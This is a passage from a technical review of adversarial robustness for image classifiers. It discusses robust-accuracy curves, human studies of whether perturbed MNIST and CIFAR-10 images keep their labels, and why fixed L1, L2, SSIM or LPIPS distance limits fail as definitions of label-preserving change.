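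Reporting results at a few thresholds is better than reporting them at one. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports L-infinity results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to show how quickly accuracy declines. Adding thresholds does not fully solve the problem, however. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two separate sets of thresholds, one classifier can be better at every threshold in the first set while another is better at every threshold in the second.

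A curve can also show that a model has adapted to the distance limit used in training. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing pictures, Risse and colleagues found curves that changed slope near that limit, which suggests that training may have moved the nearest errors just beyond it.

Cinà and colleagues summarise a robust-accuracy curve by the area under it. If the curve extends until accuracy reaches zero, this area equals the mean distance, which is 176 in the ten-picture example and depends mostly on the two ruined pictures. If the curve stops at 60, the area is 41.1, and each ruined picture counts no more than the picture at distance 70. The area therefore still depends on the choice of cut-off.

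Cinà and colleagues also use the area to measure how badly an attack overshoots. They take the nearest error that any of more than 100 attack implementations found for each image, and stop the curve at the largest of these distances, ε₀. With A for the area under the tested attack's curve, A* for the area using the nearest known errors, and ρ for the accuracy on clean images, the score is

(ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

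A score of 1 means that the attack always found the nearest known error. In the example with four missed errors, ρ is 1, ε₀ is 58, A is 40.3 and A* is 32.1. The score is 17.7 / 25.9, or about 0.68. This shows that the attack searched poorly, which would not be clear from a success rate of 60%.

A curve lets readers apply their own cut-off, but Risse and colleagues acknowledge that it does not settle which distances matter, especially when two classifiers' curves cross. At large enough distances, the attacked pictures no longer fit their labels, and evaluators who want to exclude exactly those pictures need people to look at them.

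Reporting the whole curve of success against distance also takes little extra work with a minimum-distance attack, because sorting the results of one run by distance gives the curve. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each distance, or a search over distances for each image. For the non-negative image classifiers, these distances were already available because they were needed to apply the cut-off of 60.

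## Tests of what people still recognise in perturbed images

In four studies between 2015 and 2024, researchers showed people attacked images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and asked what they saw, to find out whether the images still fit their labels. In one study, people could read most digits with up to 112 altered pixels. In another, altering about 25 pixels was often enough to turn one digit into a different one. These results differ because the researchers chose which pixels to alter in different ways.

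### Digits altered to fool a network

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, tested an attack that changes few pixels but turns each of them completely white. It works on pairs of pixels:

1. For every pair, estimate from the network's gradients how much brightening both pixels would raise the output for the target digit, and how much it would lower the combined outputs for the other nine.
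2. Take the pair for which the product of these two effects is largest, and turn both pixels white.
3. Repeat until the network answers with the target digit or the attack has changed 14.5% of the picture.

The attack reached its target 97.1% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels in its successful images, or about 32 of 784.

The researchers then recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants said whether each picture showed a digit and, if so, which one. They recognised 97.4% of the unaltered pictures as digits and named 95.3% correctly. When the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels (112 pixels), they recognised 95% as digits and named 90% correctly. Above that threshold, 71% of the answers were correct.

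The 90% is an average over all pictures below the threshold, including lightly altered ones, so it does not mean that nine in ten people could read a digit with exactly 112 altered pixels. The three parts of the study had 74, 184 and 203 participants, 461 in total, so some people may have taken part more than once.

The two-part question has an advantage over simply asking for a digit, because it separates unrecognisable pictures from those that look like a different digit. If both percentages refer to all the pictures shown, people saw no digit in about 5% of the altered pictures below the threshold and the wrong digit in another 5%. For unaltered pictures, the figures were 2.6% and 2.1%.

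The test by Papernot and colleagues shows that most of the changes did not alter the label people gave an image. It does not support their conclusion that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", because white specks on a black background are easy to see and nobody asked the participants whether they noticed any.

### Digits altered to mislead people

Sharif and colleagues compared two ways of changing an image by roughly the same distance. They recruited 399 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific and ran separate studies for L0, L2 and L-infinity. Each participant labelled 25 pictures by choosing from ten classes, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each picture appeared at its original size and at two and four times that size.

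Each study had three groups. One saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool only a network, and the third saw pictures altered to mislead people as well. The networks were the adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models from Mądry and colleagues. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Distance and dataset | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
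|---|---|---|---|
| L0, between 4% and 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 study, with 201 participants, produced the sharpest contrast. For the network-only group, the researchers used Papernot and colleagues' pixel-pair attack, limited to 15% of the pixels. The attack fooled the network on 68 of 75 digits and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average, or about 38. People read these digits just as well as they read the unaltered ones.

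For the third group, a member of the team altered the same 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, watching the network's answers and trying to change as few pixels as possible. The edits changed an average of 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35. Only 3% of the participants' answers matched the original label, and the majority vote was wrong for every picture. Their average confidence rating was 4.19, nearly as high as that of participants who saw unaltered digits, which suggests that they clearly saw a different digit.

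The edits had to change both people's answers and the network's, so under the standard definition those within the distance limit would count as successful attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues automated the search for changes of this kind. Given an 8, their method rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training digits from other classes and picks the closest match. It then takes the pixels where the two pictures differ by more than half the full range and groups them into regions. Changing some regions turns the 8 into a 3, while changing others only moves the outline a little. The method tries every combination of regions and chooses among the results using a generative model, which estimates how plausible an image is as a member of a class. Dropping the unnecessary regions halves the number of changed pixels on average.

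The researchers also made L-infinity versions by blending each digit towards one of a different class, within a limit of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel. One of them edited 50 digits by hand under such limits. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An altered digit counted as class-changed if at least 70% of the answers gave the same new label.

| Type of change | Digits whose label changed |
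|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful L0 changes covered a median of 25 pixels. At an L-infinity limit of 0.4, hand editing succeeded more than twice as often as the automated search. A low success rate for an automated method can therefore mean that the method is poor at finding changes that would mislead people.

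The figure of 55% is probably too high for the 70% rule. The text reports that people agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 images, agreed on the old one for 34 and reached no consensus on 18, which adds up to 107. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. It also reports that 14 images changed label at an L-infinity distance of 0.3, although its table gives 21%. The higher figures may count every image whose most common answer was a new label, a looser rule that the researchers used elsewhere in the analysis.

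The verdict on each altered image also rests on few answers. Forty people each saw 50 altered digits, which gave 2,000 answers for at least 350 digits, or fewer than six per digit on average. The participants were very reliable on unaltered digits, however, and agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100.

### Why 112 pixels can do less damage than 25

The pixel-pair attack picks pixels by their effect on a network's output, whether or not they matter to a human reader. White specks scattered around an 8 leave its two loops in place, so a reader can ignore a hundred of them. The method of Tramèr and colleagues picks exactly the pixels that distinguish an 8 from a 3, and a reader cannot ignore the missing part of the stroke.

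The two studies also differ in other ways, including their participants and questions. Sharif and colleagues removed most of these differences by using the same 75 digits and instructions, and nearly the same number of changed pixels. Correct answers still fell from 97% to 3%.

Testing people on an attack's own output shows how often that attack typically leaves the label intact at a given distance, which an evaluator needs to know to decide whether the attack's successes are genuine. However many of these images remain readable, they cannot prove that every image within the distance keeps its label, as the standard definition assumes. To test that assumption, researchers have to look for the worst case, the change within the limit that most damages what people see. A single image whose class has changed is enough to disprove it.

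Tramèr and colleagues found that models built to resist attacks often kept the original label for images that had been changed so much that people saw a different digit.

Attacks aimed at a network can sometimes approach the worst case by accident. Papernot and colleagues attacked a network with no special defence, starting from an entirely black picture, and produced clearly recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. Adversarially trained networks rely more on features that people also see, so attacks on them should mislead people more often.

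### CIFAR-10 pictures at a fixed distance

Each of the CIFAR-10 studies by Sharif and colleagues used 100 pictures and 99 participants, in groups of 25 to 38. For the L2 study, the researchers started each attack from an image at a distance of 6 from the original and rescaled the perturbation to that distance after every step. They chose a starting image with high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original to make a picture that people would still recognise, and one with low similarity to mislead them. In the L-infinity study, they instead raised or lowered the similarity after each step.

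At an L2 distance of 6, people labelled 89% of the high-similarity pictures correctly, not significantly fewer than the 93% for unaltered ones. For the low-similarity pictures, accuracy fell to 57%. At an L-infinity distance of 0.1, accuracy dropped significantly even for the high-similarity pictures, which were meant to remain recognisable, from 91% to 79%. For the low-similarity pictures, it fell to 36%.

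Unlike the hand-edited digits, these pictures also made people unsure. Average confidence fell from above 4.3 for unaltered pictures to about 3 for the low-similarity ones. Many of the low-similarity pictures had probably become unrecognisable rather than turned into a different object, but participants had no option to say they couldn't tell, so some of their correct answers must have been guesses. If everyone who failed to recognise a picture had guessed evenly among the ten classes, 57% correct would mean that people recognised about 52% of the pictures, and 36% correct would mean about 29%.

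Both distances are much larger than today's usual limits. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the common limit of 0.5, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. The researchers chose 6 because they found no published upper limit for imperceptible L2 changes. They acknowledge that lower thresholds might make it impossible to mislead people, but might also prevent attacks from fooling the network.

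### Invalid images at the usual CIFAR-10 limit

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examined the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. Its researchers trained a CIFAR-10 model with a record 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Under attack, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers labelled the attacked and clean versions of these images, and rated their confidence in the attacked ones as low or high. They also gave the attacked images to GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, as a fourth judge.

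An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The researchers required agreement or high confidence because, with ten classes, a single correct label could be a lucky guess. Even so, if all four judges guessed at random, at least two would be right about 5% of the time. The rule is also lenient in letting one confident correct answer outweigh three wrong ones.

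The invalid images are either *deceptive* or *ambiguous*, which correspond roughly to class-changed and unrecognisable images. In a deceptive image, the attack has added features of something else, such as a bird or a dog, so the network and most of the people give the same wrong answer. About 284 of the invalid images (39%) were deceptive. An ambiguous image shows no clear object.

The attack produced these images at the usual limit of 8/255, and many researchers had treated changes of that size as imperceptible. The strength of the model probably contributed. The paper cites earlier experiments in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily, and others in which images made to attack ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look.

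### Correcting the model's score

The researchers used the same answers to estimate how well people would do on the whole attacked test set. On average, the three people labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 difficult images correctly, or 64%. Adding the 7,371 images that the model had labelled correctly gives

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%

The estimate assumes that people would label all 7,371 images correctly, so the researchers describe it as an upper bound. If people labelled only 92% of them correctly, roughly the rate that Sharif and colleagues' participants achieved on unaltered CIFAR images, the estimate would fall to about 85%.

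The attack accounts for only part of the gap between 90.46% and 100%. The paper reports that average performance was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. People labelled between 85% and 89% of the clean versions correctly, depending on whether the 25% is in percentage points or a proportion. They would have missed roughly 300 to 400 of these images without any attack, compared with about 950 after it.

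The rule for invalid images allows a different correction. Removing the 727 invalid images from the test set raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) ≈ 79.49%

The estimate for people rises to 96.46%, and the gap between the model and people is still about 17 percentage points. Invalid images explain some of the model's errors, but most of its errors were on pictures the judges could still identify.

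Nobody checked the 7,371 images that the model had labelled correctly. Some of these may also have become invalid, which would mean that the model was marked correct for giving a label that no longer fitted. Removing such images would lower the corrected score slightly, to 78.3% if there were 500 of them.

A larger problem is that the 727 images came from attacks on one model. Attacks on another model perturb the same photographs differently, so a photograph that became unrecognisable in one case may remain recognisable in the other. The researchers propose removing the affected photographs from the benchmark. Removing them would be convenient, but a fair comparison between models would require people to judge the images from each model's own attack. It would also need more than three judges, preferably from outside the team that built the model. The team has put some of its attacked images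 into a public online quiz to collect more answers.

### Smaller tests from 2025 and 2026

Two more recent tests address the same question, although neither repeats one of the four studies. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing attacked images, with changes within 8/255, to a lecture audience at EPFL, a Swiss university. When the audience chose from a limited set of classes, they agreed with the attack's target. This fits the finding that attacks can produce deceptive images, but a short list of options makes agreement easier, and an audience that answers together is not a controlled sample.

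In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) measured how well people recognised perturbed pictures over a range of distances. His attack reverses the usual one by moving a CIFAR-10 picture at least a given L2 distance from the original while keeping the network's classification correct. Five people gave 260 usable answers, choosing from the ten classes or "cannot tell". They also saw pictures with random noise of the same L2 size for comparison.

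| Minimum L2 distance | Correct, attacked pictures | "Cannot tell", attacked pictures | Correct, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 7% | 85% |
| 1 | 88% | 6% | 73% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 0% | 81% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% | 50% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 9% | 78% | 8% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 5% |

Each distance above zero had only 12 to 23 answers for attacked pictures, so the individual figures are very uncertain. At a distance of 5, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 84%. The overall decline is too large to be chance, and the "cannot tell" answers show that most of the pictures at distances of 12 and 16 had become unrecognisable rather than looking like a different class.

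The pilot also shows that other models can be misleading substitutes for people. At a distance of 8, people labelled 37% of the attacked pictures correctly, while an independently trained network labelled 64% correctly and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, labelled 66%. In the study of the record CIFAR-10 model, people did better than GPT-4, labelling 64% of the attacked images correctly compared with its 44%.

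Some surveys test only whether people notice a change. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, participants judge whether each of 50 bird photographs has been altered, at four L-infinity levels from 1/255 to 8/255. These judgements can help set a limit for imperceptible changes, but not for label-preserving ones.

### What the results imply for an L1 cut-off

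None of these studies set an L1 limit and then asked people what they saw, but the distances they used give bounds on the L1 distance. An MNIST pixel can change by at most 1, so changing 25 pixels gives an L1 distance of at most 25. The automated method kept only pixels that differed by more than half the range, so the distance is also above 12.5. The median class-changed digit is therefore well within the cut-off of 60 from *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, but outside the limit of 10 that Tramèr and Boneh used.

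The table applies the same kind of reasoning to the four main studies.

| Altered pictures | L1 distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attack on a network, under 112 pixels (Papernot and colleagues) | Up to 112 | 90% of answers correct |
| MNIST, attack on a network, 38 pixels on average (Sharif and colleagues) | Up to 38 on average | 97% of answers correct |
| MNIST, edited by hand, 35 pixels on average (Sharif and colleagues) | Up to 35 on average | 3% of answers correct |
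| MNIST, regions from another digit, median of 25 pixels (Tramèr and colleagues) | 12.5 to 25 at the median | 55% of images changed label |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 (Sharif and colleagues) | 36 to 333 | 89% or 57% of answers correct |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 0.1 (Sharif and colleagues) | Up to 307 | 79% or 36% of answers correct |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*) | Up to 96 | 727 of 2,629 images invalid |

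These results show that some MNIST digits can change class within an L1 distance of 60. Even 10 may be too large a cut-off, because the automated search minimised the number of changed pixels rather than the L1 distance. Half of its successful images needed 25 or fewer changed pixels, and a search that minimised L1 distance might find digits that change class at smaller distances.

On CIFAR-10, the ranges are too wide to test a cut-off of 60 directly. Borji's random-noise results give a better indication for changes spread over the whole picture. For noise that follows a bell curve, the average absolute change is about 0.8 times the root mean square, so a CIFAR perturbation's L1 distance is about 44 times its L2 distance. An L1 distance of 60 therefore corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.4. The five viewers recognised 81% of the noisy pictures at an L2 distance of 2.5 (L1 about 110)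 and 50% at 5 (L1 about 220). The conversion is rough because the stated L2 distances are minimums and clipping removes some of the noise, but the results suggest that evenly scattered noise with an L1 distance of 60 does little harm to recognition.

Attacks designed for L1 concentrate their changes much more, and the evidence about how these changes look comes from computed measures. Shirian and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs under a total L1 limit of 20, with and without a cap of 4/255 on the change to each value. The cap reduced two learned measures of visual difference, LPIPS and DISTS, by 68% and 62%, while the attack kept 95% of its success rate. The researchers say that this does not show what people would notice.

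Researchers could test L1 cut-offs on MNIST without recruiting anyone, because Tramèr and colleagues published their altered digits with the labels people gave them. Computing each digit's L1 distance from its original would show how many of the images that changed class lie within 10, 15 or 60.

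## Why one distance cannot fit every image, and what can replace it

Measuring the published altered digits would help researchers choose a safer cut-off for MNIST, but no single cut-off can suit every digit. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this problem to the distance measure itself, and prove that building a measure without the problem would be as hard as building a perfect classifier.

### Where an image changes class

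Their argument starts from the oracle O, which returns an image's human label or the garbage class. For an image x with label y, the smallest class-changing distance is

ε*(x) = the smallest size of Δ for which O(x + Δ) is neither y nor the garbage class

The distance ε*(x) depends only on the picture and on how people see it, so it is the same for every classifier. It does not account for unrecognisable images, so a picture may become unreadable well before the change to it reaches ε*(x).

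The 3 that turned into a 5 has an ε* of at most 20 in L1 distance. Suppose a second digit, a bold 0, cannot become any other digit within a distance of 60. A cut-off of 40 is too loose for the 3, because it admits the 5, and too tight for the 0, because it rejects an attack at a distance of 50 that leaves the 0 readable. Lowering the cut-off to just under 20 would exclude the 5 but reject more attacks that leave the 0 readable, while raising it to 60 would accept those attacks but admit more images that no longer show a 3.

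Giving each digit its own cut-off would not be enough either, because the distance also depends on the kind of change. Suppose a 1 is drawn as an upright white bar, 20 pixels tall and 3 wide. Moving the bar one pixel sideways turns one column of 20 pixels black and another white, so the L1 distance is 40, but the digit is still a 1. Adding a stroke 8 pixels long and 2 thick at the top turns it into a 7 at a distance of only 16, so any L1 cut-off that allows the shifted 1 also allows the 7.

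The same is true of photographs. Sharif and colleagues show CIFAR-sized pictures of a dog and a horse that look much the same after a slight shift and rotation, even though each is at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original and at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values have changed. Yet other altered pictures misled many of their viewers at an L2 distance of only 6.

### Why a perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

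Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images of the same class are closer to x than any image outside it:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

L1 fails this test on the upright bar because the 7 is closer to the original than the shifted 1 is. A developer who wants a robust classifier therefore has no good limit to choose. If the limit is below 16, the classifier may still mislabel the shifted 1. If the limit is 40, a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere within it must call the 7 a 1.

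The proof that an aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier is short:

1. Suppose that somebody has an aligned distance. Store one example of each class, which for digits means ten images.
2. Measure the distance from a new digit to each of the ten.
3. The stored example of the digit's own class must be the closest, because an aligned distance puts every image of that class nearer than any other. Its label is therefore the right one.

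The result is a nearest-neighbour classifier that makes no mistakes. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance by setting it to 0 when two images have the same label and 1 when they do not.

However, alignment requires every 3 that anybody could write to be closer to a given 3 than any 8 is. A useful cut-off has a much weaker requirement, that images close to an ordinary test picture keep their label. The proof therefore rules out an easy perfect distance, but a distance could still be far better than L1 in practice. An evaluator might also want more than alignment, because the 0-or-1 distance is aligned and yet treats any two pictures of frogs as the same, however different they look.

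### Models that ignore changes people can see

If the limit is too loose, a model trained to be robust within it can learn to ignore changes that matter. Jacobsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every image. It is perfectly stable, since no perturbation can change its output, but it is useless as a classifier.

Their more realistic case is a classifier that rounds every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 before reading the digit. An attack that raises a black pixel to 0.4 has no effect, because the pixel rounds back to 0. But rounding also erases a stroke drawn in grey at 0.4, which a person can easily see. In their illustration, a 1 and a 4 become identical after rounding.

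Tramèr and colleagues tested six MNIST models on altered digits that people had given a new label. The table shows how often each model gave the same label. L0 Sparse, ABS and Binary-ABS are published defences, and Binary-ABS uses this kind of rounding.

| Model | L0 changes | L-infinity of 0.3 | L-infinity of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L0 Sparse | 38% | 19% | 27% |
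| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Trained against L-infinity attacks of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained against L2 attacks of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

All six models matched people's labels on 99% of unaltered digits, and the undefended model matched them most often on every kind of altered digit. The conflict is clearest in Binary-ABS, which keeps 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks at an L-infinity distance of 0.4 but matches people's labels only 8% of the time when an alteration at that distance makes them see a different digit.

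The percentages are consistent with samples of 55, 21 and 37 digits, so the gap between 0% and 14% at 0.3 is a difference of three digits. Greater robustness also does not always go with less agreement with people. Binary-ABS has 63% accuracy under L0 attacks, compared with 45% for L0 Sparse, yet it agrees with people more often on the L0 changes.

Comparing otherwise identical networks gives more convincing evidence. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design against L-infinity attacks with limits up to 0.4 and against L1 attacks with limits up to 15. In both series, networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less often on the changed digits. The L1 series is the most relevant to choosing a cut-off because its limits are around the customary 10 for MNIST and far below 60.

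The effect also occurs at distances beyond the training limit. A network trained at an L-infinity limit of 0.2 has little robustness left at 0.3, where its accuracy under ordinary attacks is only 6%. Yet at 0.3 and above, it still misses more class changes than an undefended network does.

A mathematical guarantee does not prevent this failure. In 2019, Huan Zhang and co-authors published an MNIST model with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 cannot alter the model's correct answer. On the 100 digits altered automatically at that distance, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, and its answers matched people's labels 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time.

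Those two figures match the shares of digits that people had not relabelled, so the model answered almost as if nobody had altered the digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, and that answer is wrong when the image has become a different digit.

### Overly robust features and data augmentation

A model that ignores real changes can still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly robust features, which predict the label within a dataset and change little under large perturbations, but are not what people use to recognise the image. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect this count, but a thinly drawn 8 with fewer bright pixels is still an 8. MNIST digits are so consistently centred and straightened that the test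 set contains few images on which such features would fail.

An artificial task shows the mechanism exactly. One feature is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. A second feature is +1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in the tidied dataset it agrees with the label, say, 95% of the time.

A classifier that uses only the second feature has 95% robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.99, because no such change can flip that feature's sign. A classifier that uses the true feature has no robust accuracy once the limit exceeds 0.5. Above 0.5, however, an attacker can reverse the true label itself, so robust accuracy as usually measured is higher for the wrong classifier.

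One remedy is to vary features that should not affect the label. The researchers trained MNIST networks on digits that the attacker could rotate and move slightly before perturbing them. These networks agreed with people more often on digits whose class had changed, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an undefended network. Robust training also became harder as the limit grew. This is desirable, because a network should not be able to keep its answer at distances where the label changes.

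Less is known about CIFAR-10, where models resist only much smaller changes. Tramèr and colleagues note that two defences targeted an L-infinity limit of 32/255, although earlier work had shown that changes of that size can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, raising the training limit from 4/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy on clean images from 87.85% to 67.66%. The larger limit may have forced the model to ignore useful detail, but larger limits are also harder to train for, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

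Researchers still use one limit for all images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines adversarial examples by a single norm bound.

### A separate radius for each image

Sharif and colleagues suggest giving each image its own threshold. They offer no method for setting these thresholds and report no measurements. They warn that without an automated method, a person might have to judge every image.

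On MNIST, the search that Tramèr and colleagues used to alter digits could give a rough estimate of ε*(x). It finds a nearby image of another class, and if people confirm that the label has changed, the distance to that image is an upper limit on ε*(x). The search takes minutes per digit, and even at one minute each, the 60,000 training digits would take one machine about six weeks. Many of the estimates would also be too large, since a person editing by hand often succeeded where the search failed.

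Even an exact radius would correct only for the differences between images. It would still exclude the shifted 1 or admit the 7.

### Structural similarity

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of two images and averages the results. In the CIFAR-10 study by Sharif and colleagues, all the pictures were at the same L2 distance, but people recognised far more of the high-SSIM pictures than of the low-SSIM ones.

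SSIM fails on other changes. The shifted and rotated horse, a 32-pixel picture, scores only 0.36 out of 1 against its original. Sharif and colleagues also compared pictures of two different animals, which scored 0.89, and a portrait before and after a face swap, which scored 0.95. Adding noise to the originals gave lower scores, 0.77 and 0.87, although the subject was still the same. An SSIM threshold that admitted the noisy pictures would therefore also admit the changed subjects.

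Combining measures does not automatically help. If an image must pass both an L1 test and an SSIM test, the shifted horse is excluded if it fails either one. If passing one test is enough, an image whose subject has changed needs to get past only the weaker test for that image.

SSIM's advantage over L2 also depends on the type of correlation used to compare them. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) asked 18 people to rate the visible damage in 360 attacked photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. The linear correlation with the ratings was 0.936 for SSIM, 0.914 for L2 and 0.517 for L-infinity. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the images, was higher for L2 (0.958) than for SSIM (0.939).

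Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable, but their results support this much better for L-infinity than for L2. They also tested PSNR, which is the mean squared change on a logarithmic scale, and its linear correlation was 0.962, higher than SSIM's. Much of L2's apparent weakness therefore came from the scale on which it was measured. Their attacks added changes to pixel values without shifting or rotating the images, so they did not test the cases where L2 does worst. They also did not test L1.

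### Learned distances and attacks on them

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares what happens inside a trained image network. The network processes both images, and its internal activations at each layer form a long list of numbers, φ(x), after rescaling. The distance is the Euclidean length of the difference:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the Lp limit in adversarial training with a limit on this distance. They tested the resulting CIFAR-10 models against an L-infinity attack, an L2 attack, one that bends the picture and one that shifts its colours. A model was counted as robust on an image only if it withstood all four attacks. The last column shows accuracy under an attack limited by LPIPS.

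| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | L-infinity of 8/255 | All four attacks | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L-infinity attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Against the worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS limit, measured by the model itself | 82.4% | 30.2% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| LPIPS limit, measured by a separate network | 71.6% | 28.7% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

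The LPIPS-trained models matched or beat the model trained on all four attacks, although none of the four was used in their training. The one with the best result was about 12 percentage points less accurate on clean images than that model, and robustness to plain L-infinity attacks was well below that of models trained specifically against them. Under the LPIPS attack, even the best model's accuracy fell below 10%.

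Laidlaw and colleagues also compared LPIPS with human judgements. Viewers saw two images for one second each and said whether they were the same or different. Average LPIPS distances for different attacks had a correlation of 0.94 with how often viewers noticed a change. The images came from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, so the study supports using an LPIPS limit to keep changes to larger photographs imperceptible. It did not test how well LPIPS predicts when the object in a 32-pixel image becomes unrecognisable.

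Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, an attacker can also fool the distance. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) changed ImageNet-100 pictures by at most 0.05 per pixel value and pushed nearly all of them past an LPIPS distance of 0.5, a level at which people should notice a difference. They then used adversarial training to make the distance harder to fool. When they used this hardened distance to limit attacks on Laidlaw and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model, the model's accuracy fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under one attack and from 9.8% to 0.2% under another.

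These drops probably overstate the weakness of the original model. Ghazanfari and colleagues used a limit of 0.5 for both distances, but their hardened version gives much smaller readings for the same change, so the same limit may permit larger changes under the hardened version. They describe the attacked pictures as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but a fair comparison of the two limits would require a test with viewers.

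Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, compared several distances on 64-pixel patches. Each of their 12,227 cases had a reference image and two distorted versions, and people had unanimously agreed which version was closer to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu then attacked the version that each distance ranked as closer, changing each value by less than 4/255, to flip the ranking. Their counts let us calculate how often each distance agreed with people both before and after the attack.

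| Distance | Agreed before the attack | Agreed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 60.5% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 37.5% |
| LPIPS | 92.4% | 20.4% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 72.4% |

LPIPS matched human judgements best before the attack and worst after it. DISTS, another learned distance, held up well under this attack, but changing a single pixel flipped 67% of its correct rankings, compared with 43% for L2 and 18% for SSIM. A distance used as a limit in attacks has to agree with people even when an optimiser is searching for its errors, as well as on ordinary distortions.

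*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses these distances more cautiously, reporting LPIPS and SSIM for its attacked images alongside the values for harmless edits. The attacks changed the images about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing, and more than resaving them as high-quality JPEGs. Such comparisons make the numbers easier to interpret and would work equally well for L1.

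### People inside the search

Salamati and colleagues let people replace the distance altogether. Their search method, an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, needs to know only which candidates are best, so nobody has to put a number on similarity:

1. Generate a small set of altered images.
2. Hide every image that the network still labels as it did the original.
3. Ask a person to choose the remaining images that look most like the original.
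4. Generate new images around those choices, and repeat.

They ran the search on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 40-pixel traffic signs. On MNIST networks trained to resist L-infinity changes, it succeeded on 46.7% to 83.3% of images, compared with 0% to 36.7% for a single-step gradient attack. The comparison favours the search because it had no L-infinity limit. The results show that readable adversarial digits exist outside the limit used in training, but not that the training failed within it.

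In a separate test, for each of ten CIFAR-10 pictures and traffic signs, 20 people chose the five closest images from up to 20 candidates. On average, a person's choices differed from the group's by 0.73 images out of five, while the five images with the smallest L1 distance differed from the group's by 1.18. The gap is modest, although the researchers stress that L1 and people disagree. But all the candidates for a picture came from the same search, so the test did not include the shifts and class changes on which L1 does worst.

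The main obstacle is time. A full search took up to 180 choices per image, so 10,000 test images would require up to 1.8 million choices. At five seconds each, that is 2,500 hours of work for one classifier, and another classifier would need a new search.

### Vision-language models as judges

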